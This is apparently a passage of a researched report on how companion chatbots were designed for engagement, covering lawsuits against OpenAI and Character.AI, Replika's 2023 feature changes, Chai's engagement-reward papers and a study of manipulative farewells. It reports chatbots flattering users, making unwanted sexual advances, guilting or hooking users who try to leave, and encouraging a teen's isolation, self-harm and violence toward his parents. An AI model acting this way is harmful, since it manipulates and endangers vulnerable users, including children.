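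Oregon, which sued on 17 November, makes the most specific claim about growth. It alleges that OpenAI made ChatGPT's answers overly affirming and "calculated to tell users exactly what they want to hear" because it was pushing for more users, according to Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*. Legal Reader's *Oregon Sues OpenAI for Endangering Child and Misleading Parents* quotes a related allegation that ChatGPT "prioritizes" children's preferences "to keep them engaged". These allegations resemble The Wall Street Journal's account of LUPO, the training on users' head-to-head choices. Press accounts of the suit don't mention any internal evidence that growth was the purpose.

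Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said no particular incident in the state prompted the suit, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). Oregon is suing under its unfair trade practices law and seeks at least $2.035 billion. OpenAI responded to the states by citing safeguards such as parental controls and break reminders, and in the Florida case it also cited a tool that estimates users' ages. These measures are relevant to how safe ChatGPT is now, but they don't address the claim about why its earlier models flattered users.

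### Where the claims stand

| Claim | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Admitted | OpenAI's statement of 26 August 2025, quoted by Edelson PC |
| The April 2025 update was too flattering | Admitted | OpenAI's postmortems; the update came after Adam Raine's death |
| OpenAI told ChatGPT not to quit conversations about mental health | Documented | The Model Spec of May 2024 and its February 2025 revision |
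| OpenAI changed the self-harm rules to increase engagement | Alleged | Edelson PC's inference from the rules and their timing |
| Internal data showed a rise in crises after May 2024 | Alleged | Edelson PC, "on information and belief" |
| The push for more users made ChatGPT overly affirming | Alleged | Oregon's complaint, through Engadget |
| ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death | Contested | OpenAI denies it and cites earlier risk factors |
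| Adam's misuse of ChatGPT contributed to the harm | Contested | OpenAI's answer; the family disputes its account |
| Twelve California cases belong in one proceeding | Ruled on | San Francisco Superior Court, on procedure only |
| The Soelberg estate can sue in federal court alongside the Adams case | Ruled on | Judge Seeborg, on procedure only |

### Proof of harm and proof of motive

The Raines could win without proving that anyone at OpenAI looked at usage data. Under California law, as their lawyers describe it, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Neither test depends on why the company chose the design. A chatbot could give a boy the same harmful answer whether OpenAI made it warm on the advice of therapists or to raise daily use.

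The company's state of mind matters more for damages. TIME reports that the October amendment changed the family's theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase an award. According to TIME, the lawyers will have to prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them. That proof would not by itself show that OpenAI was pursuing engagement, because a company can disregard a known risk for other reasons, such as wanting to launch before Google.

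If discovery produced an email in which a manager asked for a warmer model because it would raise the daily return rate, that would be strong evidence of an engagement objective, but it wouldn't show that the change contributed to Adam's death. A court would also have to consider his history, what ChatGPT told him and what would probably have happened if it had answered differently. His growing use of ChatGPT could be a result of his distress as well as a cause, so it doesn't settle whether the change contributed.

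## Replika: erotic role-play removed and restored in 2023

In February 2023 the companion chatbot Replika stopped engaging in erotic role-play, which its maker, Luka, had offered to paying subscribers. Seven weeks later Luka restored the feature for existing users. People often conclude that the company removed it for safety and then relented to protect its revenue, but Luka's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, gave other reasons for both decisions. No public figures show how many subscribers Luka lost during those seven weeks.

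### The split with OpenAI

Luka, a San Francisco company, launched Replika in 2017 and markets it as good for emotional wellbeing, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025). In 2020, Replika was using a language model that OpenAI made available to outside developers.

Replika boomed during the pandemic, and OpenAI's safety and policy researchers began to look at it more closely. Artem Rodichev, then Replika's head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexually charged exchanges were common. Users showed signs of dependence when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled distraught users writing on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies.

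Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the company's model on questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes answered with disturbing, detailed guidance. In memos and on Slack, staff argued about companionship and emotional manipulation. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't say which company ended the arrangement.

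Krueger said that "training chatbots to engage with people and keep them coming back presented risks", and that some of the harm to users was foreseen. She said this years later, after the trouble with GPT-4o, but the memos and Slack debate date from the time. OpenAI's staff had therefore discussed emotional dependence on chatbots about five years before the sycophantic update.

### Romance as a paid feature

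Replika had 2 million users in March 2023, including 250,000 paying subscribers, according to company figures reported in *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). A $69.99 annual subscription let users make the chatbot a romantic partner and get extras such as voice calls. Roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their chatbot, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024).

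Rodichev told Tong that Replika put more emphasis on sexual content after realizing it could increase subscriptions. Kuyda disputed that Replika had lured people with promises of sex. She said the company had briefly advertised "NSFW" (not suitable for work) pictures during an experiment with "hot selfies", but she didn't consider the pictures sexual because the characters weren't fully naked. Rodichev was not a neutral witness, since he had by then left to run another chatbot company. But he had worked at Replika for seven years, and the company's ads support his account. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported that the ads promoted the paid version and often targeted people without partners.

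Kuyda gave Motherboard a different explanation for the romance. She said Replika was always meant to be a friend, but that generative models had come to write 80 to 90 percent of the conversation. Some users started romantic relationships, and the chatbot took the conversations further. It also made unwanted advances, and some people complained that their companions tried to start erotic role-play after they had said they weren't interested or were underage.

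Training on users' reactions could have contributed. In May 2023 Luka told the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, that it fine-tuned the model using reactions such as "like", "love" and "offensive", along with users' ratings of whole conversations. The Garante's later decision in the case, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), records this account. If people who enjoyed flirting reacted more often than others, their feedback could have made the model flirt more with everyone. That is conjecture, since nobody has published a test of it. Luka's description doesn't mention return rates or subscriptions, but the Garante had asked about personal data, not commercial aims.

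### The Italian order and the removal

On 2 February 2023 the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to IAPP's *Garante bans AI chatbot from processing Italians' personal data*. Children's safety was one of the Garante's main concerns. Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and it didn't block those who said they were minors.

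De Freitas and colleagues date the removal of erotic role-play to the following day. Luka gave users no warning. Companions worldwide that had joined in before now gave replies such as "let's change the subject". The Italian order applied only to people in Italy, and Luka complied by blocking access from there, so removing the feature everywhere else went further than the order required.

Kuyda told Tong that the removal had nothing to do with the Italian ban or pressure from investors. She said she had felt the need to set safety and ethical standards proactively. "We're focused on the mission of providing a helpful supportive friend," she said, adding that she meant to draw the line at "PG-13 romance". She also said that Replika had never promised adult content.

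The timing makes it very likely that the order played some part. On 31 March, when Luka asked the Garante to lift the ban, it listed its restrictions on sexual conversations among the steps it had taken with reference to the order. That seems to conflict with what Kuyda had told Tong, but it doesn't prove that she was wrong about the original motive, because Luka had reason to mention any change that might help get the ban lifted.

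Luka removed the feature shortly after Vice reported complaints that the chatbots had become "unbearably sexually aggressive", according to Business Insider (2023). An investor told Tong that many leading venture capital firms avoid pornography to protect their reputations. Removing a popular paid feature could therefore have helped Luka commercially as well as hurt it.

### Grief and the loss of identity

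Travis Butterworth, a 47-year-old leatherworker in Denver, had "married" his Replika, Lily Rose, in the app. After the change, he told Tong that Lily Rose was "a shell of her former self". So many Reddit users were distressed that moderators of Replika forums posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

De Freitas, of Harvard Business School, and his colleagues measured the reaction to the removal using 12,793 posts from Reddit forums about Replika in January and February 2023. They used two language models to sort the posts by tone and emotion. The number of posts rose from about 93 a day before the removal to 374 a day after it. Negative posts rose from 23 a day to 141, and positive posts from 24 to 60. Many of the apparently joyful posts were ironic, nostalgic or about ways around the filter.

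The researchers then checked whether the mood on these forums normally worsens in February. The average daily share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 but fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022. Subtracting the 2022 change from the 2023 change leaves an effect of 12 points. They made the same comparison with another Replika update, in June 2023, and the negative share fell by four points after it, so users don't react this way to every update.

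Two of the researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled as sad. Sixty-five explicitly expressed sadness, 60 linked it to changes in the person's Replika, and 40 linked it to losing that Replika. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of the total) to 63 (0.65%), a fivefold increase in share but still a small number of posts. People who post on such forums are probably more attached to their companions than most users, and they were reading one another's complaints.

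The researchers' explanation is that people felt their companion had lost its identity. They argue that people judge whether someone is still the same person mainly by deep traits such as character and morality, so a partner who suddenly rejects them seems to have become someone else. They tested this in an experiment with 320 users of various companion apps. Some imagined an update that made their companion cold and uninterested in them, and others imagined one that changed nothing. The researchers also told half of each group that users could switch back to the original companion.

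| Imagined update | Mourning score without the option to switch back | Mourning score with the option |
|---|---|---|
| No change in the companion | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

Scores ran up to 100. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so the experiment is good evidence that the imagined coldness caused the higher scores. A statistical analysis suggested that a sense of lost identity accounted for much of the effect. The option to switch back reduced mourning, but mourning remained well above the level in the group whose companion hadn't changed. However, people were predicting their feelings about an invented event.

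In another experiment, even an improvement caused some mourning. People who imagined that their companion had become capable enough to talk to thousands of users, and to love hundreds of them at once, scored 40 on mourning, compared with 14 for people who imagined no change.

*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) reports that De Freitas and colleagues later studied the Replika removal alongside the launch of GPT-5. Research on these two events in *Nature Human Behaviour* covered 54,861 posts, according to a Czech news report, Centrum.cz's *AI se po aktualizaci začala chovat jinak*. Replika users mostly expressed sadness, while ChatGPT users were more often angry, and many of them were protesting the loss of GPT-4o. Landes reports in *People Are Falling in Love With AI Chatbots* that negative posts about Replika rose from 13% to 38%. The daily averages in the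 2024 paper imply a smaller rise, from about 25% to 38%, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

These findings make it hard to describe the case simply as a conflict between safety and retention. Luka cited safety as its reason for the change, but the change itself distressed users. Their attachment to Replika kept them coming back and also made it harder to alter the chatbot without hurting them.

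### The return in March

On Friday 24 March Kuyda announced that anyone who had signed up before 1 February could switch back to the earlier version. She wrote that the abrupt change had been "incredibly hurtful", and that the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were", according to Inquirer's *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*. People who joined later would not get the option. For them, Luka planned to work with relationship experts and psychologists on a separate app for romantic relationships.

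Kuyda avoided saying that Luka had restored erotic role-play, telling Business Insider that the company was only giving existing users access to an earlier version and would "continue to not support any erotic content going forward". On 30 March the outlet corrected its article to say that Replika had not restored the feature. But Butterworth had switched back to the earlier version and found that Lily Rose was immediately sexual again. On 31 March Luka told the Garante that users active on 1 February had access to sexual conversations but new users did not.

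### Was it about revenue?

The case for a revenue motive is circumstantial but reasonable. Luka made its money from subscriptions and gained most of its customers by word of mouth, so losing loyal users would have reduced both revenue and referrals. It also restored the feature to the users who could cancel their subscriptions.

The nearest thing to public evidence of cancellations is a count by De Freitas and colleagues of posts containing the word "refund". There were 3 before the removal (0.1% of posts) and 321 after it (3.3%). People who mention refunds haven't necessarily asked for one, and one person can post many times. Luka's figure of 250,000 subscribers is of little use without a January figure to compare it with. Digital Magazin's *KI-Companion-Apps 2026* puts paying subscriptions at about 500,000 but gives no source, and growth over three years wouldn't show how many people cancelled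 in the seven weeks between the removal and the restoration.

If all 250,000 subscribers paid $69.99 a year, they brought in roughly $17.5 million, and losing one in ten would have cost Luka $1.75 million a year. The real total could have been much higher, because monthly subscribers paid $19.99 a month. The largest fine Italy had threatened was more than the low estimate of a year's subscription revenue.

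The day after the announcement, Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had switched back. This seems to be only weak evidence against a revenue motive, because users had had just a day to switch and some may not have known they could. Butterworth had learned of the change only by reading Reddit. The number of people who switched also depends on whom Kuyda counted as eligible. At 2%, for example, it would be 40,000 if she meant all 2 million users, equivalent to 16% of the number of subscribers, or 5,000 if she meant only subscribers.

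Luka's refusal to offer the feature to new users is better evidence that revenue was not its only motive, since the company gave up a selling point that Rodichev said had worked. Luka may have done this to satisfy the Garante, but the cut-off date was an odd way to protect children. Luka told the regulator that it had added age checks to its registration pages, but the users who got erotic role-play back had registered before those checks existed.

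The date makes more sense if Luka wanted to make amends to existing users, as Kuyda said, or to keep them as customers. Both motives lead to the same decision, because users who get a lost partner back are probably less distressed and less likely to cancel. Luka may also have worried about its reputation, since Reuters had published Tong's account of heartbroken users six days before the announcement. Luka depended on subscriptions, so it almost certainly considered the risk of losing them, but no public evidence shows that this risk decided the matter. Neither Kuyda nor Rodichev mentioned daily users or return rates in their published remarks on the feature.

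### The Italian proceedings since 2023

In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend its ban if Luka met conditions that included age checks and a clearer privacy policy. Luka had promised that users in Italy would have no sexual conversations. It planned to offer them a free version and a paid one that was romantic but not sexual. The romantic content would give users a reason to subscribe, and Luka argued that requiring a payment card would serve as an extra age check.

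The Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka in its *AI* press release of 19 May 2025. It found that on 2 February 2023 Luka had no age checks, had not identified a legal basis for its use of personal data and had an inadequate privacy policy. Luka had offered no defence on the age checks. The Garante also found that the newer age checks were easy to get round. A child could register with a false date of birth and later enter the real one without losing access, and the 24-hour wait after a failed attempt didn't apply in a browser's private mode.

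These findings concern data protection, and the Garante made none about why Luka removed or restored erotic role-play. An appeal was pending when the Garante announced the fine. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI, almost entirely on a procedural point, according to PPC Land, but that ruling doesn't decide Luka's case.

In May 2025 the Garante opened a second investigation, this time into how Luka trains its model. It asked what kinds of personal data Luka uses, how the company assesses the risks and whether it anonymises the data. Luka's answers could show which user reactions shaped Replika's behaviour, but the published questions don't cover how the company decides which version of the chatbot people get.

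## Chai: a developer that published its engagement experiments

Outsiders have to infer Luka's motives from interviews and timing, but Chai, a small company that also makes a companion-chatbot app, published its aim. In March 2023 Irvine and colleagues wrote that the "critical property to optimise" in a social chatbot is how engaging and entertaining it is. They explained how they had turned users' behaviour into a reward and reported the results of testing it. The public record contains no comparable document for OpenAI.

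### From users' behaviour to a reward

The team started with GPT-J, a freely available language model, and fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland. They then trained a second model to recognize engaging answers. Paying people to judge answers is slow and expensive, so the team used what users did next as the labels for 50 million partial conversations, each ending with an answer from the chatbot.

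Under one rule, an answer counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages. If someone left after the chatbot's fifth answer, the first three answers counted as engaging and the last two did not. Under another rule, an answer counted as bad if the user pressed the button to get a different one. The team also tried star ratings, but 84% of these were the maximum four stars, and they were less useful for lengthening conversations.

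For their reward model, the researchers trained GPT-2, a much smaller language model, to read the end of a conversation and predict the label. When a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four answers, the reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one. The team described this as a first step towards training the chatbot itself by reinforcement learning. Drafting 16 answers instead of four made conversations about 14% longer still, but it cost more, and each extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%.

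The first rule penalizes replies that end a conversation well. Someone who writes "I'm off to bed" and gets "Good night" usually stops there, so the rule labels that reply bad, while it labels a reply that draws the person into two more messages good. Meta's experiment with heart reactions had the opposite flaw, since it rewarded replies that came just before people left.

### Longer conversations and returning users

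The team's main measure was mean conversation length:

$$\text{MCL}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{C\in D}|C|$$

Here $D$ is the set of conversations in a test and $|C|$ is the number of messages the user sent in conversation $C$. The researchers first compared each reward model with the plain chatbot for about twelve hours, or longer if a group had produced fewer than 20,000 conversations. Reward models that beat the previous best went on to a 30-day retention test with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

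On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's 531,044 conversations had ten or fewer messages, but about 500 had more than 5,000. Conversations that long make an average unstable, so the team counted only those of up to 100 messages. The cutoff is a reasonable statistical fix, but it leaves out the people whose use of the app is most worrying. A conversation that grows from 90 messages to 110 also drops out of the average.

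In one 30-day test, the team compared three reward models with no reward model at all:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative, so a 30% gain would raise the share of users active on day 30 from 10% to 13%. The reward model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least of the three, but the margins of error on retention are about 4.5 points, so the difference between the last two rows could be chance.

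Asking for a different answer is closer to preference feedback than to an engagement metric. So even at a company that set out to maximize engagement, avoiding answers that people rejected increased retention more than prolonging the conversation did. The paper's abstract obscures this finding. According to the abstract, a gain of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a gain of more than 30% in retention, but the version with the 30% gain lengthened conversations by only 17%, and the largest gain in length in the results section is 54%. The paper also has placeholders such as "X%" in place of some numbers, so its exact figures deserve some caution. The general finding is more reliable because the team used large, randomly assigned groups.

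The researchers didn't measure users' well-being, such as whether people became less lonely, slept less or came to depend on the chatbot. They also didn't check whether the chatbot told the truth. Truth matters less in fiction than in advice about a marriage, but people use companion chatbots for both. The paper also doesn't describe what kind of answer the reward model had learned to prefer. Better storytelling, flirting, flattery and cliffhangers could all have raised engagement. Chai released its data and models, so other researchers could investigate this.

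### Safety measured by retention

A month later, Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) asked in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* whether making Chai's chatbot safer would drive people away. Chai lets users rewrite the chatbot's answers, and the team trained some versions on these edits. An automated classifier estimated how likely each version's answers were to be free of toxic language.

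| Version | Safety score | Retention at day 30, compared with the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on novels | 50.5% | – |
| Also fine-tuned on safer literature | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then trained on users' safe edits only | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Instead trained on all users' edits | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| Trained on all edits, with a safety filter added | 62.2% | +34.5% |

The version trained on all the edits was less safe than the original chatbot but retained more users than the safest version. Adding a filter then improved both safety and retention. The researchers concluded that safety can be good for business. The results support this for toxic language, although the paper gives no group sizes or margins of error. But the researchers also identified an "optimal" range of safety, meaning the range where retention was highest, and the safest of the five versions was above it.

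Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (June 2023) described in *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* how the company screened characters and images before other users could see them. They tracked safety by the share of words in conversations that appeared on a list covering hate speech, self-harm, sex and violence. That share fell after major updates, but a chatbot could urge someone to stop seeing their friends without using any word on the list. The company continued to use people's ratings and suggested answers to update its reward.

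In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) called user engagement "the main objective function" and defined it as average time spent per visiting user. They preferred this to retention, which they thought might not match what they cared about. OpenAI's public position on time spent is roughly the opposite.

Chai's researchers tested a system that picked one of three small models at random to write each answer. Over 30 days, it beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 on both engagement and retention, and the researchers described its conversations as higher in quality. But they had fine-tuned the small models on conversations and used Chai's reward model to choose among the models' drafts, and they describe no such preparation for GPT-3.5. The result shows that Chai could match a much larger model on the metrics it was optimizing, but it is weak evidence that the conversations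 were better in any other sense.

### What Chai has said about safety since

In 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on Chai. In a Motherboard report copied in the AI Incident Database, co-founder Thomas Rialan, who had helped write the engagement paper, said it would be wrong to blame the makers of GPT-J. He said Chai itself had done "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging". His admission shows what the company was trying to do, but it doesn't establish what caused the death. Chai added a message with a suicide hotline for users who bring up suicide.

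The company continued to advertise its optimization. Mozilla's review *Chai* (2024) quotes the company as saying that it "obsessively" optimizes its models to make them more entertaining. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Padilla (2025), US senators asked chief executive William Beauchamp how Chai protected minors. In October 2025, Australia's online safety regulator required Chai and three competitors to answer similar questions, according to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*.

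In February 2026, Chai (2026) announced annual recurring revenue of $68 million and said that rapid growth brought greater responsibility. Parts of its safety statement repeat the 2023 framework almost word for word. In July, while Apple was reviewing the app, Chai (2026) said that Beauchamp believed the latest version was its safest yet, and that the company had long put "human benefit" at the center of its research. Its papers from 2023 and 2024 contain formulas for conversation length, time spent and retention, but none for human benefit. The claim may still be sincere, since a company can believe that entertaining people is good for them.

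### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

In theory, rewarding a chatbot for continued conversation should make it more likely to discourage people from leaving. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps, including Chai, respond when someone says goodbye. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. In three sets of real conversations, people did so in between 11% and 23% of conversations, and were more likely to in long ones.

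To test the apps, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user and exchange four messages with a companion. They then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They did this 200 times per app, or 1,200 times in all. No real user wrote these messages, although the abstract calls them "real farewells". Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply to a farewell was emotionally manipulative.

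They found manipulation in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. The study's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Madhyamam's *AI companion apps use emotional manipulation to keep users engaged* gives 43%, which doesn't match these figures and may come from an earlier draft.

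About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. A fifth used guilt by implying that the chatbot would suffer, and about a sixth gave the user a reason to stay, such as an offer to reveal something. In the rest, the chatbot demanded an answer, ignored the goodbye or acted out physically holding the user back.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes, say goodbye and receive one of six replies at random. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies in an imagined exchange and rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

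| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Hook: there is "one more thing" to say | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads with the user to stay | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Every manipulative reply to a goodbye kept people longer than the neutral one. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that engagement after a goodbye rose as much as 14-fold. That figure refers to messages sent after the manipulative reply, and it looks large partly because so few people wrote anything after a neutral one. The manipulative replies kept people for about 80 extra seconds, and they worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

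The researchers' statistical analysis attributed the effect of the hook largely to curiosity, and some of the extra messages after each of the five manipulative replies to anger. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Angry participants wrote more but didn't stay longer. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of participants had repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, while others asked "Are you threatening me?" All of these messages count as engagement when it is measured by mean conversation length.

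The most aggressive replies also made people much more likely to say they would quit, so a company that used them might lengthen conversations at first but later lose users. The hook didn't have this effect, so a company that tested it on conversation length and stated intention to quit would find no problem. People may have some natural protection, since the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that those who sense a manipulative intent are less easily held by curiosity. However, the participants were paid and had only just met the chatbot, so the experiments can't show how someone responds after a year with the same companion.

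### Where clingy replies come from

De Freitas and colleagues write that researchers still need to find out how the behaviour arises. A company could have trained the model to do it, or instructed the model to keep people talking. The model could also have picked it up from fiction, where lovers often beg each other to stay. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, whose creators may have deliberately made them possessive.

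Chai's result is a good reason to be cautious about inferring companies' objectives from how their chatbots respond to goodbyes. Its researchers had published a reward for keeping people talking, yet its chatbots were the least manipulative among the five commercial apps, so a ranking based on goodbyes would have placed Chai as the least interested in engagement. With 200 replies from each app, chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Chai and even the next lowest, Character.AI. Chai may have changed its models and rewards since 2023, so the result doesn't show that the old reward was harmless.

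Because a person has to design product features, they are easier to interpret than a model's pleading, which it might have learned from a novel. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, found that Replika, Linky and Paradot reward people with in-app currency the first time they open the app each day.

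## Character.AI: what the lawsuits put on record

Chai published its engagement experiments, but most of what outsiders know about the design of Character.AI, a much larger competitor, comes from lawsuits. Since October 2024, families and states have alleged that the company built its chatbots to keep children talking. Some of these claims are based on company records or interviews with the founders, and others are the lawyers' inferences. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, settled several of the families' suits in early 2026. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

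### The product and its usage figures

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (a different De Freitas from the Harvard researcher who studied Replika) left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI. They launched the website in September 2022 and the mobile app in May 2023, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). Users talk to characters, which the company or other users create by writing a name, a description and some example dialogue.

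Kentucky's figure for time spent comes from a 2025 Fast Company article, which reported that users chat for more than 2 billion minutes a month. The complaint also cites over 20 million monthly users, which implies an average of about 100 minutes per user a month, or just over three minutes a day. This estimate is rough because the two numbers come from different outlets. Some people may also chat far more than the average, like those who had the extremely long conversations on Chai's app.

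In the interviews Kentucky quotes, Shazeer talks about launching quickly and giving users freedom, not about how long they stay or how often they return. In January 2023 he called the work "experimental science" and said the most fun part was to "let people use it however they want". That April he said the founders had wanted to "launch as fast as we can". These remarks support the claim that the company released its product hastily, but they don't show that it aimed for long sessions.

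Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue. Heavy use may have attracted them, but Kentucky says Shazeer raised money on the strength of his record at Google.

Character.AI later told the bankruptcy court that it had "amassed a large and engaged user base", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). It also told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that a "safe and engaging experience" remained a top priority. Any entertainment company might use such language, and neither statement describes how Character.AI trains its models.

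### The Garcia complaint

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023, shortly after he turned 14. He died by suicide in February 2024. On 22 October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, filed a *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) in federal court against Character.AI, its two founders, Google and Google's parent, Alphabet. She alleges, among other things, that the app was a defective product and that the company negligently failed to protect children.

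Her lawyers say the company designed its characters to blur the line between fiction and reality. They quote its advertising, which promised "AIs that feel alive" that could "hear you, understand you, and remember you". According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, the suit also says the app "misrepresents itself as a real person" and as a lover.

Kentucky's complaint reproduces some of the evidence in Garcia's. In one exchange, a character based on *Game of Thrones* encourages Sewell to be involved only with it. Sewell wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the character. This is strong evidence that he was attached to it, but the chats alone don't show why the model wrote as it did. A model playing a possessive lover from a fantasy series could produce the same lines even if its training never rewarded engagement.

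Garcia alleges in her complaint that the defendants encouraged minors to spend "hours per day" talking to characters, but she cites no source. She also says they emailed Sewell about the app several times. Her lawyers mention the emails only to show that the company did business in Florida, and they don't describe the contents. The emails could have been invitations to come back, which would be a product feature meant to raise return rates, or receipts for his $9.99 monthly subscription.

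Garcia (2025) made a broader argument in written testimony to the US Senate, criticizing the chatbots for having a memory "that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". The Raines' lawyers make much the same claim about ChatGPT's memory. Both claims have the same weakness, which is that memory has other uses. A character needs to remember the story so far to tell it well, so Character.AI had a reason to add memory even if it never considered return rates.

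A Character.AI spokeswoman declined to comment on the litigation but said the company had introduced new safety measures over the past year, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

### The founders and Google

The case against Google depends largely on what the founders did there. De Freitas had led the team behind LaMDA, a conversational language model. Google refused to release an earlier version, Meena, because it "didn't meet the company's AI principles around safety and fairness", according to a press report that Garcia's complaint quotes. Her lawyers allege, only "on information and belief", that the founders left to develop the technology without Google's restrictions, and that Google understood this and contributed money, staff and technology.

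In August 2024, about six months after Sewell's death, Google made a $2.7 billion deal to license Character.AI's models and rehire its founders. Google has said it played no role in developing Character.AI's products. In March 2025, Character.AI's spokeswoman said the two companies had no ongoing relationship.

The founders' history is better evidence that they knew about the risks than that they wanted people to spend more time on the app. Even on the risks, Kentucky's complaint goes further than the April 2023 interview it quotes. The complaint says Shazeer publicly acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release". In the interview, he said large companies worry about launching products that "can say anything", and that it was a matter of weighing risk against gain.

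### The May 2025 ruling

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway denied most of the defendants' request to dismiss Garcia's suit. In ruling on such a request, a judge assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. She therefore made no finding about how Character.AI designed its app or what caused Sewell's death.

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred the suit. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report on the Free Speech Center's website. She said the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", Futurism reported. But she found that the company could invoke its users' right to receive the chatbots' words.

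This left the speech question open. Some headlines, such as Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), suggested that the judge had settled it. The Star's version of the AP report, *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025), is more careful and says that she rejected the argument "at least for now".

On product liability, according to Law360, Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concern faults in the app itself, not the ideas its characters express. A missing age check is clearly a fault in the app. A reward that trained the model to prolong conversations would probably count as one too, since it would be part of how the company built the app. A character's plea for the user to stay is harder to classify, because it consists of words but may result from a design choice. To argue that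 the plea was a defect, a plaintiff would want evidence of how the company trained the model.

Conway dismissed a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, but let the product liability claims continue against the company, the founders and Google. She also found that Garcia's allegations could support an inference that Google had actual knowledge of the defect. Law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that at this stage she could not consider evidence from Google about what it had done to correct the problem since 2021.

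Free-speech advocates thought the ruling was wrong. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that it "misses the mark", and *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the civil liberties group FIRE, calls the First Amendment analysis cursory. FIRE says courts have for decades rejected similar suits against other media. That comparison fits the content of a story better than it fits a system that a company can adjust using data on each child's behaviour. In response to the ruling, Character.AI said it cared deeply about users' safety and wanted to provide a space that was "engaging and safe".

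### The other families

Two families in Texas sued the same defendants on 9 December 2024. Their *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence* (2024) identifies parents and children only by their initials. Kentucky's complaint cites it as a case of self-harm after interactions on the app. Doe (2025), who is probably one of the Texas plaintiffs, testified anonymously to the Senate that a chatbot had encouraged her son to hurt himself and turned him against his family. She also said chatbots had told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to their limits on his screen time.

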